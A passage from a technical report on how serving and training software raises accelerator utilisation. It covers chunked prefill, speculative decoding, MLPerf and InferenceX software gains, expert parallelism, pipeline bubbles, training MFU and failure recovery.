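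Prefill creates a second conflict. Orca and the original vLLM started new requests as soon as they had room, which kept batches large, but a long prompt could delay the next token for every other request. For Falcon-180B, processing a prompt of 4,000 tokens took about 1,150 milliseconds, while a decode step with 32 requests took about 200. Agrawal and colleagues saw pauses of several seconds in vLLM.

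The serving engine Sarathi-Serve cuts each prompt into chunks and adds one chunk at a time to the decode steps. Decoding is memory-bound, so it leaves arithmetic units idle that can process the chunk with little added time. Small chunks keep pauses in decoding short but use the chip less efficiently. Efficiency also depends on how well the chunk size fits the fixed-size tiles in which the chip processes matrices. In some cases, chunks of 257 tokens instead of 256 made prefill 32% slower.

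Agrawal and colleagues compared engines by capacity, the highest request rate an engine can sustain while keeping latency under a limit. For Mistral-7B, the strict limit required 99% of tokens to arrive within 0.1 seconds of the previous one. Sarathi-Serve had up to 2.6 times vLLM's capacity for Mistral-7B on one A100 and up to 3.7 times for the larger Yi-34B on two. An engine with high throughput can still have low capacity by this measure, so a serving gain means little unless the latency limit is stated. Other engines run prefill and decode on separate chips to avoid the conflict between them.

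### Speculative decoding: guessing several tokens ahead

Batching uses idle arithmetic units to process other users' requests, while speculative decoding uses them to speed up a single request. A small draft model predicts tokens, and the large model checks them. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced the method and a rule for deciding which predictions to keep.

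To check a guessed token x, the engine compares q(x), the probability that the draft model gives it, with p(x), the probability that the large model gives it. If q(x) is no larger than p(x), the engine keeps the guess. Otherwise, it keeps the guess with probability p(x)/q(x). At the first rejection, it discards the later guesses and replaces the rejected token with one drawn from the tokens where p(x) exceeds q(x), in proportion to p(x) − q(x). If it keeps every guess, it gets one more token from the same run of the large model.

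This leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The large model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The draft model proposes A 80% of the time, and the engine keeps it with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so A comes out 60% of the time. In the 20% of cases where the engine rejects A, it outputs B instead. The draft model proposes B in another 20% of cases, so B comes out 40% of the time, and both totals match the large model's probabilities.

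The probability that the engine keeps a guess is the overlap between the two distributions. Its average over many contexts is the acceptance rate:

**α = average of Σ min(p(x), q(x))**

In the example, it is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If the draft model makes γ guesses per round and each has the same independent chance α of passing, then the expected number of tokens per run of the large model is

**(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)**

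With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, this is 3.69. The speed-up is this value divided by 1 + γc, where c is the time for one run of the draft model relative to one run of the large model.

A draft model with a higher acceptance rate does not always make decoding faster. Leviathan and colleagues tested T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, on a translation task with one request at a time. A draft model with 77 million parameters had an acceptance rate of 0.75 and made decoding 3.4 times faster. One with 800 million parameters had a rate of 0.82, but each of its runs took much longer, so decoding was only 1.7 times faster. Across both tasks they tested, the best draft model made decoding 2.3–3.4 times faster.

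#### Which kind of gain is it?

Speculative decoding is hard to classify as a utilisation gain or an algorithmic gain because it performs extra operations. With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, the large model checks six positions per run but produces only 3.69 tokens on average. If the draft model takes almost no time or compute, decoding is 3.69 times faster but uses 1.63 times as many operations.

This can enter the identity in two ways, depending on what F counts. If F counts every operation performed, F rises by a factor of 1.63 and U by a factor of 6, so a much larger utilisation gain outweighs what looks like an algorithmic loss. If F counts only the operations the large model needs for the tokens that users receive, as MFU does, F stays the same and U rises by a factor of 3.69. The rejected guesses then count as redundant work, like the recomputation in FlashAttention.

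Speculative decoding is a utilisation gain for most purposes, although its sampling rule is a new algorithm in the everyday sense. An algorithmic gain in the sense of fewer operations would help even on a fully busy chip, and speculative decoding doesn't. *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (2025) makes the general point that any such method reaches its maximum speed-up when it has used all the computing capacity that was previously wasted.

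Speculative decoding competes with batching for the same idle capacity, so forecasters can't simply multiply the two gains. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several variants in vLLM on H100s. One was EAGLE, which replaces the separate draft model with a small add-on to the large one. Its speed-up for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems fell from 1.73x with one request to 1.21x with a batch of 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports a steeper decline for a coding agent built on Qwen3-8B. The newer EAGLE-3 was over 2.5 times faster than ordinary decoding with one request, but slower when the maximum batch size exceeded 32. Kong (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, found the same tendency when he varied the rate of incoming requests, which is closer to how a live service works.

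Speculative decoding sometimes gives a larger speed-up as batches grow. In the tests of *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), the speed-up grew with batch size for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, though it shrank for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. With long texts, reading the KV caches can keep even large batches limited by memory bandwidth, which leaves arithmetic units free to check the guessed tokens.

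Speculative decoding's guarantee of an unchanged output also holds only up to rounding. Liu and colleagues found that answers differed in length with and without it, even when the model always picked its most likely token. But answer lengths also changed with the batch size when speculative decoding was off, so the researchers attribute the differences to rounding and the order of parallel operations.

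Some recent models come with built-in layers that guess several tokens ahead, known as multi-token prediction, so they need no separate draft model.

### How busy serving chips are in practice

Utilisation figures for serving are easy to misread. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) profiled vLLM on a version of the H100 with somewhat faster memory and a lower peak compute rate than the one in the example. With batches of one to eight requests, a standard counter of processing-unit activity read 6.5–12.7% during the main matrix multiplications of decode.

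Even a reading of 12.7% overstates the useful work, because the chip's matrix instruction works on 64 rows at a time and each request fills only one row in decode. With a single request, the other 63 rows are empty, so that reading would correspond to about 0.2% of peak, similar to the worked example. With 32 requests, the counter read about 72% for one model, although half the rows were still empty and the chip was mostly waiting for memory.

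Those are laboratory measurements under a constant load. Real traffic rises and falls, so a provider with enough chips for the busiest hour will have too few requests to fill its batches at other times. *ROSE* (2026) describes a replay of 24 hours of recorded production requests on eight H800s, which are of the same generation as the H100. Average utilisation was 18.9% for the processing units and 14.3% for main memory.

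In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) monitored 756 GPUs in a university cluster for 31 days. They looked for periods of at least five seconds in which a program was loaded but the chip did almost nothing. In long-running serving jobs, these periods accounted for 48% of the energy used. An idle chip still draws a lot of power while a program is loaded. In one example, it drew about 110 watts, compared with 35 after the program ended.

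A university cluster isn't typical of commercial services, so Lei and colleagues also replayed five request records derived from OpenAI, Qwen and Azure data. The share of energy spent in this idle state ranged from 7% to 65%. They kept the number of chips fixed, so the share might be lower for a provider that can move chips to other work when traffic falls.

Figures from commercial clusters show a similar pattern, but for memory instead of arithmetic. *Harvest* (2026) cites two weeks of data from a major cloud provider's inference cluster, where GPUs used 43% of their memory on average and half the readings were below 29%. Memory can still limit the batch despite these low figures, probably because it runs out at busy times and on heavily used models, while many other chips have too few requests to fill theirs.

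These figures suggest that a lot of installed capacity still sits idle, although none of them is an MFU for a large provider's live service. Better batching can't use that capacity when there are too few requests to batch. Lei and colleagues tried concentrating the requests on fewer chips, which saved energy but made users wait substantially longer. *ROSE* instead proposes filling the quiet periods with work for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the results.

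## How much new software sped up inference on unchanged accelerators

The tests of vLLM and Sarathi-Serve each measured one new idea. Serving software also improves through many smaller changes, and public benchmarks measure their combined effect. When engineers repeat a benchmark on the same chip with the same model, any gain must come from the software or its setup. These comparisons are natural experiments, but messy ones, because different companies often produce the two results.

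### How MLPerf Inference and InferenceX work

The industry consortium MLCommons holds a contest called MLPerf Inference about every six months. In its "closed" division, all submitters run the same trained model on the same prompts and must stay above an accuracy threshold. In the offline scenario, every request is available from the start and only total throughput counts. In the server scenario, requests arrive over time and the system must keep latency under set limits. For version 6.0, MLCommons (2026) added an interactive scenario with tighter latency limits for DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons at length before it answers.

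MLPerf submitters choose their own software, number of chips and number format, so two results for the same model and type of chip can differ in precision. Such differences matter over long periods. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports a 5.58-fold rise in performance since version 4.0, but new hardware, new software and the move to 4-bit numbers all contributed.

InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX, is an open-source benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, say they rerun their tests continuously because new software comes out about once a week, while new chips come out about once a year. Each test fixes the model, the precision and the length of prompts and answers, and produces a curve of throughput per GPU against the speed each user gets.

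Throughput per GPU can fall very steeply as each user's speed rises. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU. The measured size of a software gain can therefore depend heavily on the user speed used for the comparison.

### What changed between two MLPerf rounds

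The largest recent gain on unchanged hardware is on the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with fast links between them. Nvidia compared the rack's first MLPerf entries, in version 5.1 (September 2025), with its entries in version 6.0 (April 2026).

| Model and scenario | Version 5.1 (tokens/s per GPU) | Version 6.0 (tokens/s per GPU) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
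| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

The cloud company Nebius submitted the DeepSeek-R1 server result, and its *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* confirms it, listing 64,510 tokens per second on eight GPUs, or 8,064 each. The version 5.1 entry used all 72 GPUs, so the two aren't quite comparable. On a full rack, Nebius reached 575,580 tokens per second, or 7,994 per GPU, which is 2.75 times the version 5.1 rate.

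CoreWeave, another cloud company, reports a smaller gain on the same kind of rack, with twice the version 5.1 result in the server scenario. Both teams were experienced and had the same hardware and much the same software available, so part of Nebius's 2.75-fold gain must come from how well it configured its system. A typical customer may get less.

For both models, the server gain was larger than the offline gain. A latency limit can produce this pattern because a faster step also leaves room for a larger batch. Suppose a decode step takes 8 milliseconds plus 0.5 milliseconds per request in the batch. A limit of 12 milliseconds per token then allows eight requests. If better kernels cut all step times by a quarter, a step takes 6 milliseconds plus 0.375 milliseconds per request, and the same limit allows 16 requests. Throughput at the limit doubles. In an offline test with a fixed batch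 size, the same kernels would raise throughput by only a third.

The full-rack results fit this explanation. Server throughput on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 50% of offline throughput in version 5.1 to 85% in Nebius' version 6.0 entries. The 2.75-fold gain in server throughput therefore combines a 1.6-fold gain in offline throughput with a 1.7-fold gain from losing less throughput to the latency limits. The 1.6-fold gain is a better guide for work that can wait, such as processing documents overnight.

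At the other extreme, Lambda, also a cloud company, reports a gain of up to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B between the same two rounds. Its server of eight B200s produced about 160,400 tokens per second offline. Lambda credits newer versions of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving engine, and of CUDA, the software layer beneath it. But its baseline was an entry by the computer maker Lenovo, so some of the gain could come from differences between the two companies' settings.

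Differences between the two models help explain the gap. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough for each GPU to run its own copy, so the GPUs don't have to exchange data to compute an answer. It is also dense, meaning every token uses all its parameters, and engineers had been tuning software for models like it for years. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and is a mixture of experts (MoE), in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Running it across many GPUs creates communication and load-balancing problems that dense models mostly avoid.

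### Fused kernels and better balancing

Nvidia credits the gains on DeepSeek-R1 in the server and offline scenarios to several changes, including faster kernels. The kernel speedup came partly from fusing several kernels into one, as FlashAttention does for attention.

The other was a better division of prompts between GPUs. In the arrangement Nvidia used, different GPUs handle the attention of different requests, then work together on the rest of the model. If one GPU gets a long prompt, the others have to wait for it. For example, if seven GPUs need 10 milliseconds each and the eighth needs 20, the step takes 20 milliseconds. Spreading the same work evenly would cut that to 11.25 milliseconds, making the step 1.78 times as fast.

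Both are utilisation gains. For the new interactive scenario only, Nvidia names four more techniques: disaggregated serving, wide expert parallelism, multi-token prediction, and routing that compares how much computing a request would take in different parts of the system. That scenario had no earlier results, so MLPerf gives no before-and-after figure for these techniques.

### Disaggregated serving

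In disaggregated serving, one group of GPUs does prefill and another does decode. A prefill GPU computes the prompt's KV cache and sends it over the network to a decode GPU, which generates the answer. This keeps long prompts from interrupting other users' answers and lets engineers choose the batch size, the number of chips and the division of the model separately for each phase. The drawbacks are extra network traffic and the risk that one group sits idle while the other is overloaded.

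How much disaggregated serving helps depends on the rest of the software. Patel and colleagues found that it gave more throughput per GPU on Nvidia's chips at almost all user speeds. On AMD's MI355X, it was better only with large batches and slow output per user, and at higher speeds it was worse than keeping both phases together. The theoretical models they used predicted a clear advantage there too, so they blame poorly optimised kernels and communication code.

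### Wide expert parallelism

Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs, and wide expert parallelism spreads them over many more GPUs than a single server holds. This helps with decoding because decoding is usually memory-bound, and in an MoE model much of the time goes into reading the experts' weights.

Suppose a layer has 256 experts, each token uses eight of them, and every GPU handles 64 requests. On eight GPUs, each GPU stores 32 experts, and each expert processes 16 tokens per step on average. On 64 GPUs, each GPU stores four experts, but the total batch is eight times as large, so each expert processes 128 tokens on average. Each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic but reads an eighth as many expert weights.

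But the GPUs then have to send each token to its experts and collect the results at every MoE layer, which requires a fast network. At 60 tokens per second per user, Patel and colleagues found that each GPU in a GB200 rack, the GB300's predecessor, produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary eight-GPU server. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage had nearly disappeared, because the small batches used at that speed can run well within one server. The software's benefit thus depends partly on the hardware that links the GPUs.

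Some experts also receive more tokens than others, so the other GPUs have to wait for the ones hosting them. Lambda tested BLAZE, which diverts a token from an overloaded expert when the model scores another expert about as highly. Throughput rose by 3.9%, and the wait for the first token, among the slowest 1% of requests, fell from 2.9 to 2.0 seconds. But BLAZE sends some tokens to different experts, so it fails the test of mathematical equivalence for a utilisation gain. Lambda says that accuracy stayed within MLPerf's requirements. MLCommons has not verified Lambda's BLAZE results.

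### Multi-token prediction

In multi-token prediction (MTP), developers train extra layers to predict tokens beyond the next one. During inference, these layers replace the draft model in speculative decoding. Nvidia's version predicts up to three tokens at a time. Patel and colleagues found that MTP sped up inference on the B200 and the MI355X by about the same proportion.

During serving, MTP raises utilisation in the same way as other speculative decoding. But it needs extra layers in the model, which take additional operations to train, so an operator whose model lacks them can't get the gain from a software update alone. MTP is therefore partly a change to the model, and its speed-up should count as a pure utilisation gain only when the old and new software both run a model that already has the layers.

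MTP probably did not contribute to the factor of 2.77. MLCommons mentions speculative decoding only for the new interactive scenario, and Nvidia doesn't list it among the causes of the server gain.

### Do the gains shrink as software matures?

The MLPerf results suggest that software gains are large just after a new chip or type of model appears and small once engineers know both well. The gain was 2.77 for a fairly new MoE model on a new rack, 1.52 for an older dense model on the same rack, and at most 1.09 for a small dense model on the B200. These cases differ in several ways at once, so they can't prove the pattern. InferenceX offers a better test because it tracks several chips on one model. Patel and colleagues report these changes for DeepSeek-R1:

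| Chip and serving software | Period | Change in throughput per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| H200, TensorRT-LLM | October 2025 to February 2026 | None |
| B200, SGLang | October 2025 to February 2026 | Doubled at some user speeds |
| GB200 rack, TensorRT-LLM | Just over a month | Maximum up 20% |
| MI355X, SGLang, 4-bit | December 2025 to January 2026 | Up to doubled |

The H200, the oldest chip in the table, didn't improve, while the newer chips all did. Patel and colleagues say that the H200's software had been excellent from the start, already close to the theoretical limit for this task. The B200 made only minor gains from December to January, so much of its doubling may have come in the first months. AMD's software was further behind, which is consistent with the MI355X's large gain.

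A new model can also create room for improvement on an old chip. Between two versions of vLLM, the H200 and B200 both sped up steadily on gpt-oss-120B, an open MoE model from OpenAI. AMD's older MI300X and MI325X made only marginal gains on that model. Some improvements in AMD's private version of the software had not yet reached the public version for the MI325X, so an operator who switched to the public version could lose speed.

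There is little evidence on older chips. Four months of H200 results can't show how much the chip's software had improved before October 2025, and long comparisons are difficult because the benchmarks change. Five of the eleven data-centre tests in MLPerf 6.0 were new or updated, and InferenceX drops older models. Published gains on unchanged hardware therefore come mostly from the early months of a chip or model, when they should be largest according to the pattern, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate the factor of 2.77 in six months to 7.7 in a year.

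The results from late 2026 are inconclusive. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* claims that software raised performance by up to 1.6 times between version 6.0 and version 6.1, published in September. That is less than the previous round's best case, as the pattern would predict, but Nvidia doesn't name the model or scenario, so it is unclear whether performance on DeepSeek-R1 kept improving. Hardwareluxx reports gains of up to 36% for Intel over the same period. Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, debuted with up to 3.7 times the throughput of the GB300 version, and its software is as early in its development as the GB300's was a year before.

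### How much the baseline matters

Every speed-up in these comparisons depends on how good the earlier result was. Nvidia was the only chipmaker to enter DeepSeek-R1 in version 5.1, when both the test and the GB300 rack were new to MLPerf. It had little time to tune its entry and no competitor to beat, so the baseline was probably weak. The company also chose which comparison to put in its headline. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia, AMD and Intel each present their results in the way that favours their products.

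InferenceX is more independent, and the doubling it found on the B200 suggests that large early gains aren't just an effect of how companies select MLPerf results. But engineers from Nvidia and AMD help SemiAnalysis tune its tests, so its results may also be better than most operators get.

An immature baseline also affects comparisons between chips. In version 5.1, the GB300 rack produced 2,907 tokens per second per GPU in the DeepSeek-R1 server scenario, 5.2 times the H200's 556 in unverified Nvidia tests. With the software of version 6.0, the ratio to the same H200 figure is 14.5. A forecaster who takes 14.5 as the gain from new hardware and then multiplies by 2.77 for better software would count the software gain twice.

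### A large gain at very high speed

Software that is mature for large batches can still be inefficient for a single user. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, an engine built to maximise output speed, on GLM-5.1, an open mixture-of-experts model. At 8-bit precision, TileRT on eight B200s gave one user 340 tokens per second. The best conventional engine result at that precision was 113.6 tokens per second, even with the newer B300 and multi-token prediction.

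Conventional engines launch thousands of kernels one after another, and each has to start up, finish and write its results to main memory. With only one request, these delays dominate the running time. TileRT compiles the whole decode phase into a single kernel that keeps running, so it can load data, calculate and communicate at the same time. The eight B200s can read 64 TB per second and each token needs about 42 GB of weights, so memory bandwidth limits decoding to about 1,500 tokens per second without speculative decoding. TileRT's result is less than a quarter of that, which leaves room for further gains.

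This speed reduces total output, because TileRT can handle only one request at a time on each server. It processed about 160 tokens per second per GPU, including prompt tokens. A conventional engine on a GB300 rack, using 4-bit numbers and MTP, processed about 240 while giving each user 154 tokens per second. Xiaomi and Z.ai, the developer of GLM, use TileRT for premium fast services and can run it on GPUs they already own.

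However, the gain may not last long for any one model. Engineers have to plan TileRT's single kernel around a particular model, and a new attention mechanism or way of choosing experts can make much of that work useless. When SemiAnalysis published its results, TileRT supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and InferenceX had already removed GLM-5.1 from its main tests.

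## Why utilisation in large training runs has changed little

The MLPerf and InferenceX comparisons keep the chip fixed. Successive large training runs rarely do, because developers tend to move to more chips, newer chips or both each time. The best public record of utilisation in these runs is the MFU that developers report. In the table, Megatron-LM is Nvidia's training code, PaLM is a language model from Google, and MegaScale is a system that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used for a model with 175 billion parameters. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the MegaScale figure, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Meta's figures for Llama 3.1, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the figure for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model.

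| Run | Chip | Number of chips | Precision | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (2019) | V100 | 1 | 16-bit | 30% |
| PaLM (2022) | TPU v4 | about 6,000 | 16-bit | 46% |
| MegaScale (2024) | Nvidia GPUs | 12,288 | 16-bit | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | H100 | 8,192 | 16-bit | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, larger cluster | H100 | 16,384 | 16-bit | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, long texts | H100 | 16,384 | 16-bit | 38% |
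| Llama 4 (2025) | H100 | about 32,000 | 8-bit, against the 16-bit peak | 39% |
| Beam (2026) | B300 | – | against the 16-bit peak | 21% |

Without Beam, the highest figure is less than twice the lowest, even though the clusters grew from one chip to about 32,000.

Llama 4's 39% is measured against the H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, although the training run used 8-bit numbers. The chip's 8-bit peak is twice as high, so against that peak the figure would be about 20%. The 16-bit figure is still useful for comparing speeds. It means that each chip did about as much useful work per second as in the Llama 3.1 run. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) also measures 4-bit training against the 16-bit peak.

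Beam also achieved more throughput per chip than its 21% utilisation suggests. The B300 has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, so 21% is about 470 TFLOP/s per chip, compared with 400 for Llama 3.1 on the larger cluster. The mixture-of-experts design probably explains some of the low percentage. Each expert processes only part of the batch, so the chip reuses each expert's weights less.

Small clusters can also have low MFU. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21% on up to 512 GPUs, with 31% over the best stretch. A later training phase on 64 GPUs averaged only 8%, which the paper attributes to data-dependent processing and masking.

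Utilisation is measured against a chip's advertised peak speed, which isn't always reachable. In *LLMQ* (2025), a large matrix multiplication reached about three quarters of that speed on an L40S, a smaller Nvidia GPU, and a similar test reached 108% on a consumer card, the 5060 Ti. Differences of a few percentage points in utilisation between chips therefore mean little.

### Splitting a model across chips

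Much of the lost utilisation comes from making thousands of chips work on one model. Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB at two bytes each, but an H100 has only 80 GB of memory. Training also needs room for gradients, which show how to change each parameter, and for the optimiser state, running statistics that guide the changes. Developers have to split all this across chips, and every way of splitting it requires communication between them.

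In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different texts and then average their gradients. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) that each copy has to receive about two numbers per parameter at every training step. The method saves no memory by itself, since every copy has its own parameters and optimiser state.

ZeRO removes some of this duplication by giving each copy only a share of the optimiser state. Its basic form adds no traffic because averaging gradients already takes two stages. Each copy first collects the average for its own share of the parameters, then sends it to the others. With ZeRO, each copy updates its share between the two stages and sends out new parameters instead of gradients. Splitting the parameters as well saves more memory, but the chips then have to fetch parameters each time they need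 them. As a compromise, Meta had the chips training Llama 3.1 keep the fetched parameters after the forward pass, which used more memory but avoided fetching them again for the backward pass.

Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across chips, so each chip stores and multiplies only a piece. The chips must then combine their partial results at every layer before continuing. This needs very fast links, so Meta kept tensor parallelism within servers of eight GPUs.

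Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different groups of chips. Only the intermediate results at the boundaries between groups cross the network, so traffic is low, but later groups have to wait for earlier ones.

### Idle time in the pipeline

To shorten this wait, developers cut each batch into micro-batches and send them through the pipeline one after another. With k stages and m micro-batches, the share of time that a stage sits idle, known as the bubble, is

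**bubble = (k − 1) / (k − 1 + m)**

In a pipeline with k stages and m micro-batches, the last stage waits k − 1 turns for the first micro-batch to arrive, then works for m turns. The backward pass mirrors this. With 16 stages and 32 micro-batches, the bubble, or share of time a stage is idle, is 15/47, or 32%. With only 16 micro-batches, it is 48%.

Interleaving shrinks the bubble by giving each group of chips v separate slices of the model instead of one continuous block. Every micro-batch then passes through the groups v times, which replaces m in the formula with v × m but increases network traffic.

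The formula helps explain why Llama 3.1's MFU fell from 43% to 41% when Meta doubled the cluster. Meta kept the total batch at 16 million tokens, so each copy of the model received 16 texts per step instead of 32. If each text was one micro-batch and each of the 16 groups had eight slices, the most that the model's 126 layers would allow, the bubble would grow from 5.5% to 10.5% and lower an MFU of 43% to just under 41%. The real schedule may have differed, but this estimate is close to the observed drop.

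A newer schedule can remove the bubble entirely. Earlier stages depend on only part of the backward pass, so chips can postpone the rest, which computes the gradients for their own weights, until they would otherwise be idle. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, this requires at least 2k − 1 micro-batches and about twice as much memory as interleaving.

### Memory-bound steps and recomputation

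Cutting the work into smaller micro-batches also pushes matrix multiplications towards being memory-bound, because a chip has to read its weights again for each micro-batch. With 8-bit numbers, multiplying square matrices on an H100 takes about 900 rows and columns to keep the arithmetic units busy. Other steps, such as normalisation, do few operations per byte at any size.

The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display can hide this loss. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that this figure can stay high in memory-bound steps while MFU drops, because a chip waiting for data still counts as busy.

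Recomputation also lowers MFU. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes an image and video generation model that trained on 256 GB200 GPUs with an MFU of 26%. Counting recomputed operations raised the figure to 33%, close to the 34% that hardware counters showed, so about a fifth of the operations were repeats. Meta avoided recomputation when training Llama 3.1 on texts of about 8,000 tokens by freeing memory as soon as the program no longer needed it.

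### Failures and effective training time

All the chips in a large run depend on each other, so one fault can stop thousands of them. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Llama 3.1's training had 466 interruptions. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and hardware caused about 78% of those. Meta still spent over 90% of the time on useful training.

That is one interruption every 2.8 hours. The run could stay above 90% only if each interruption took up at most 17 minutes on average, including time spent redoing any work lost since the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state). A cluster ten times as large, with the same failure rate per chip, would be interrupted every 17 minutes, so recovery at Llama 3.1's speed could take up nearly all the time.

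Failure rates per chip vary a lot. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs at Meta, and 2.7 hours for the Llama 3 run, which used more GPUs. If failures had risen in proportion to the number of GPUs, the Llama 3 run would have failed about every half hour.

Effective training time has improved much more than MFU. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Meta's OPT-175B run, on 992 A100s, had over 40 interruptions in two weeks. Apparently for the same run, it gives an ideal time of about 25 days and an actual time of 57, so only 44% of the time was effective. ByteDance later reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs using ByteRobust. Some of OPT's delay may have had other causes, but going from 44% to over 90% doubles the useful work from each chip. MFU doesn't reflect this gain if it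 is measured only while a run is working.

Beam's developers report both kinds of figure. Their MFU was 21% in steady operation and 18% when they included the warm-up after restarts.

### What a flat percentage hides

Llama 3.1's 41% utilisation took far more engineering than its gain of 11 percentage points over Megatron-LM suggests. Megatron-LM reached 30% on a single V100, which didn't have to exchange data with other chips, while Llama 3.1 used 16,384 chips that exchanged data throughout the run.

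Faster chips also lower utilisation if the software stays the same, as with FlashAttention-2 on the H100. Peak arithmetic speed rose 7.9-fold from servers with V100s to servers with H100s, but memory bandwidth rose only 3.7-fold. Suppose a training step on the older chip spends 80% of its time on arithmetic at full speed and 20% waiting for memory. On the newer chip, the arithmetic takes 80/7.9 = 10.1 units of time and waiting for memory takes 20/3.7 = 5.4 units, so utilisation falls from 80% to 65%. Engineers have to cut memory traffic by more than half to get back to 80%.

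The speed of links between servers kept up better with arithmetic speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph list an eightfold increase in link speed from the V100 to the H100, about the same as for arithmetic. But from the A100 to the H100, links became only twice as fast, while arithmetic became 3.2 times as fast.

Larger clusters introduce additional losses. For example, 1,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would deliver 5 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP/s at 50% utilisation. If utilisation fell to 40% with 10,000 of the same chips, the cluster would deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP/s, or eight times the compute from ten times the hardware.

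If engineers then bring utilisation back to 50%, they raise the output of the new cluster by a quarter. Someone who compares only the two training runs would see 50% both times and conclude that software had contributed nothing. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes uses a similar example, in which utilisation falls from 60% to 40% on a larger cluster and then recovers. He would count the recovery as part of the growth in compute, to avoid counting it twice, but it is still a utilisation gain for the owner of the larger cluster. Estimates of the total gain from such work range from 2-fold to 20-fold partly because they use different baselines.

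### How far utilisation could fall in larger runs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to split a training run across a given number of GPUs. In their simulations of three-month runs for dense models on H100s, MFU stayed above 80% of what a single GPU can sustain until the run reached about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 500 times the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP budget for Llama 3.1. In 2024, they expected the largest runs to reach about 10²⁸ FLOP in three years if training compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year.

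Batch size can't grow as fast as the cluster. Beyond a certain size, extra texts in a batch add little information about how to improve the model. In their main scenario, the largest useful batch grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with 1,000 times the compute can use a batch only about three times as large. To finish in the same three months, it needs 1,000 times as many chips. Each chip then gets a smaller piece of work and spends more of its time moving data.

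Once network bandwidth limits training, they expect utilisation to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times the chips would then deliver 4.6 to 5.6 times the compute, compared with eight times in the example above.

A harder limit comes from latency, the minimum time that each training step takes however many chips share it. One estimate assumes a model with 100 layers, which needs 400 matrix multiplications one after another in each step. At 9 microseconds each, including communication, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which leaves time for about 2.2 billion steps in three months. With 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule of thumb is one parameter for every 20 training tokens, which gives about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, the limit for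 a three-month run is roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and adding more chips wouldn't raise it.

These limits are very sensitive to the assumptions. The latency limit grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Llama 3.1 used 16 million tokens per batch and 126 layers, and those numbers raise the limit about tenfold. If batches could grow with the cube root of compute, as DeepSeek's researchers found in their experiments, utilisation would start to fall at 3 × 10³³ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic.

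Better hardware helps most when several parts improve together. In the simulations, cutting latency tenfold raised the threshold to 10²⁹ FLOP, and connecting all the GPUs with links as fast as those inside a server raised it to 4 × 10²⁹. Doing both raised it to 5 × 10³¹. The model ignores failures, so the threshold could be lower for real clusters. Cost may also limit training runs before the hardware does, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

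### From one job to a whole fleet

MFU describes a single job while it is running. A company's accelerators can also sit idle between jobs or wait for a job to start, and none of that time appears in the MFU. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, describe how Google measures this across the TPUs it uses for internal work. They multiply three fractions:

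**fleet goodput = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput**

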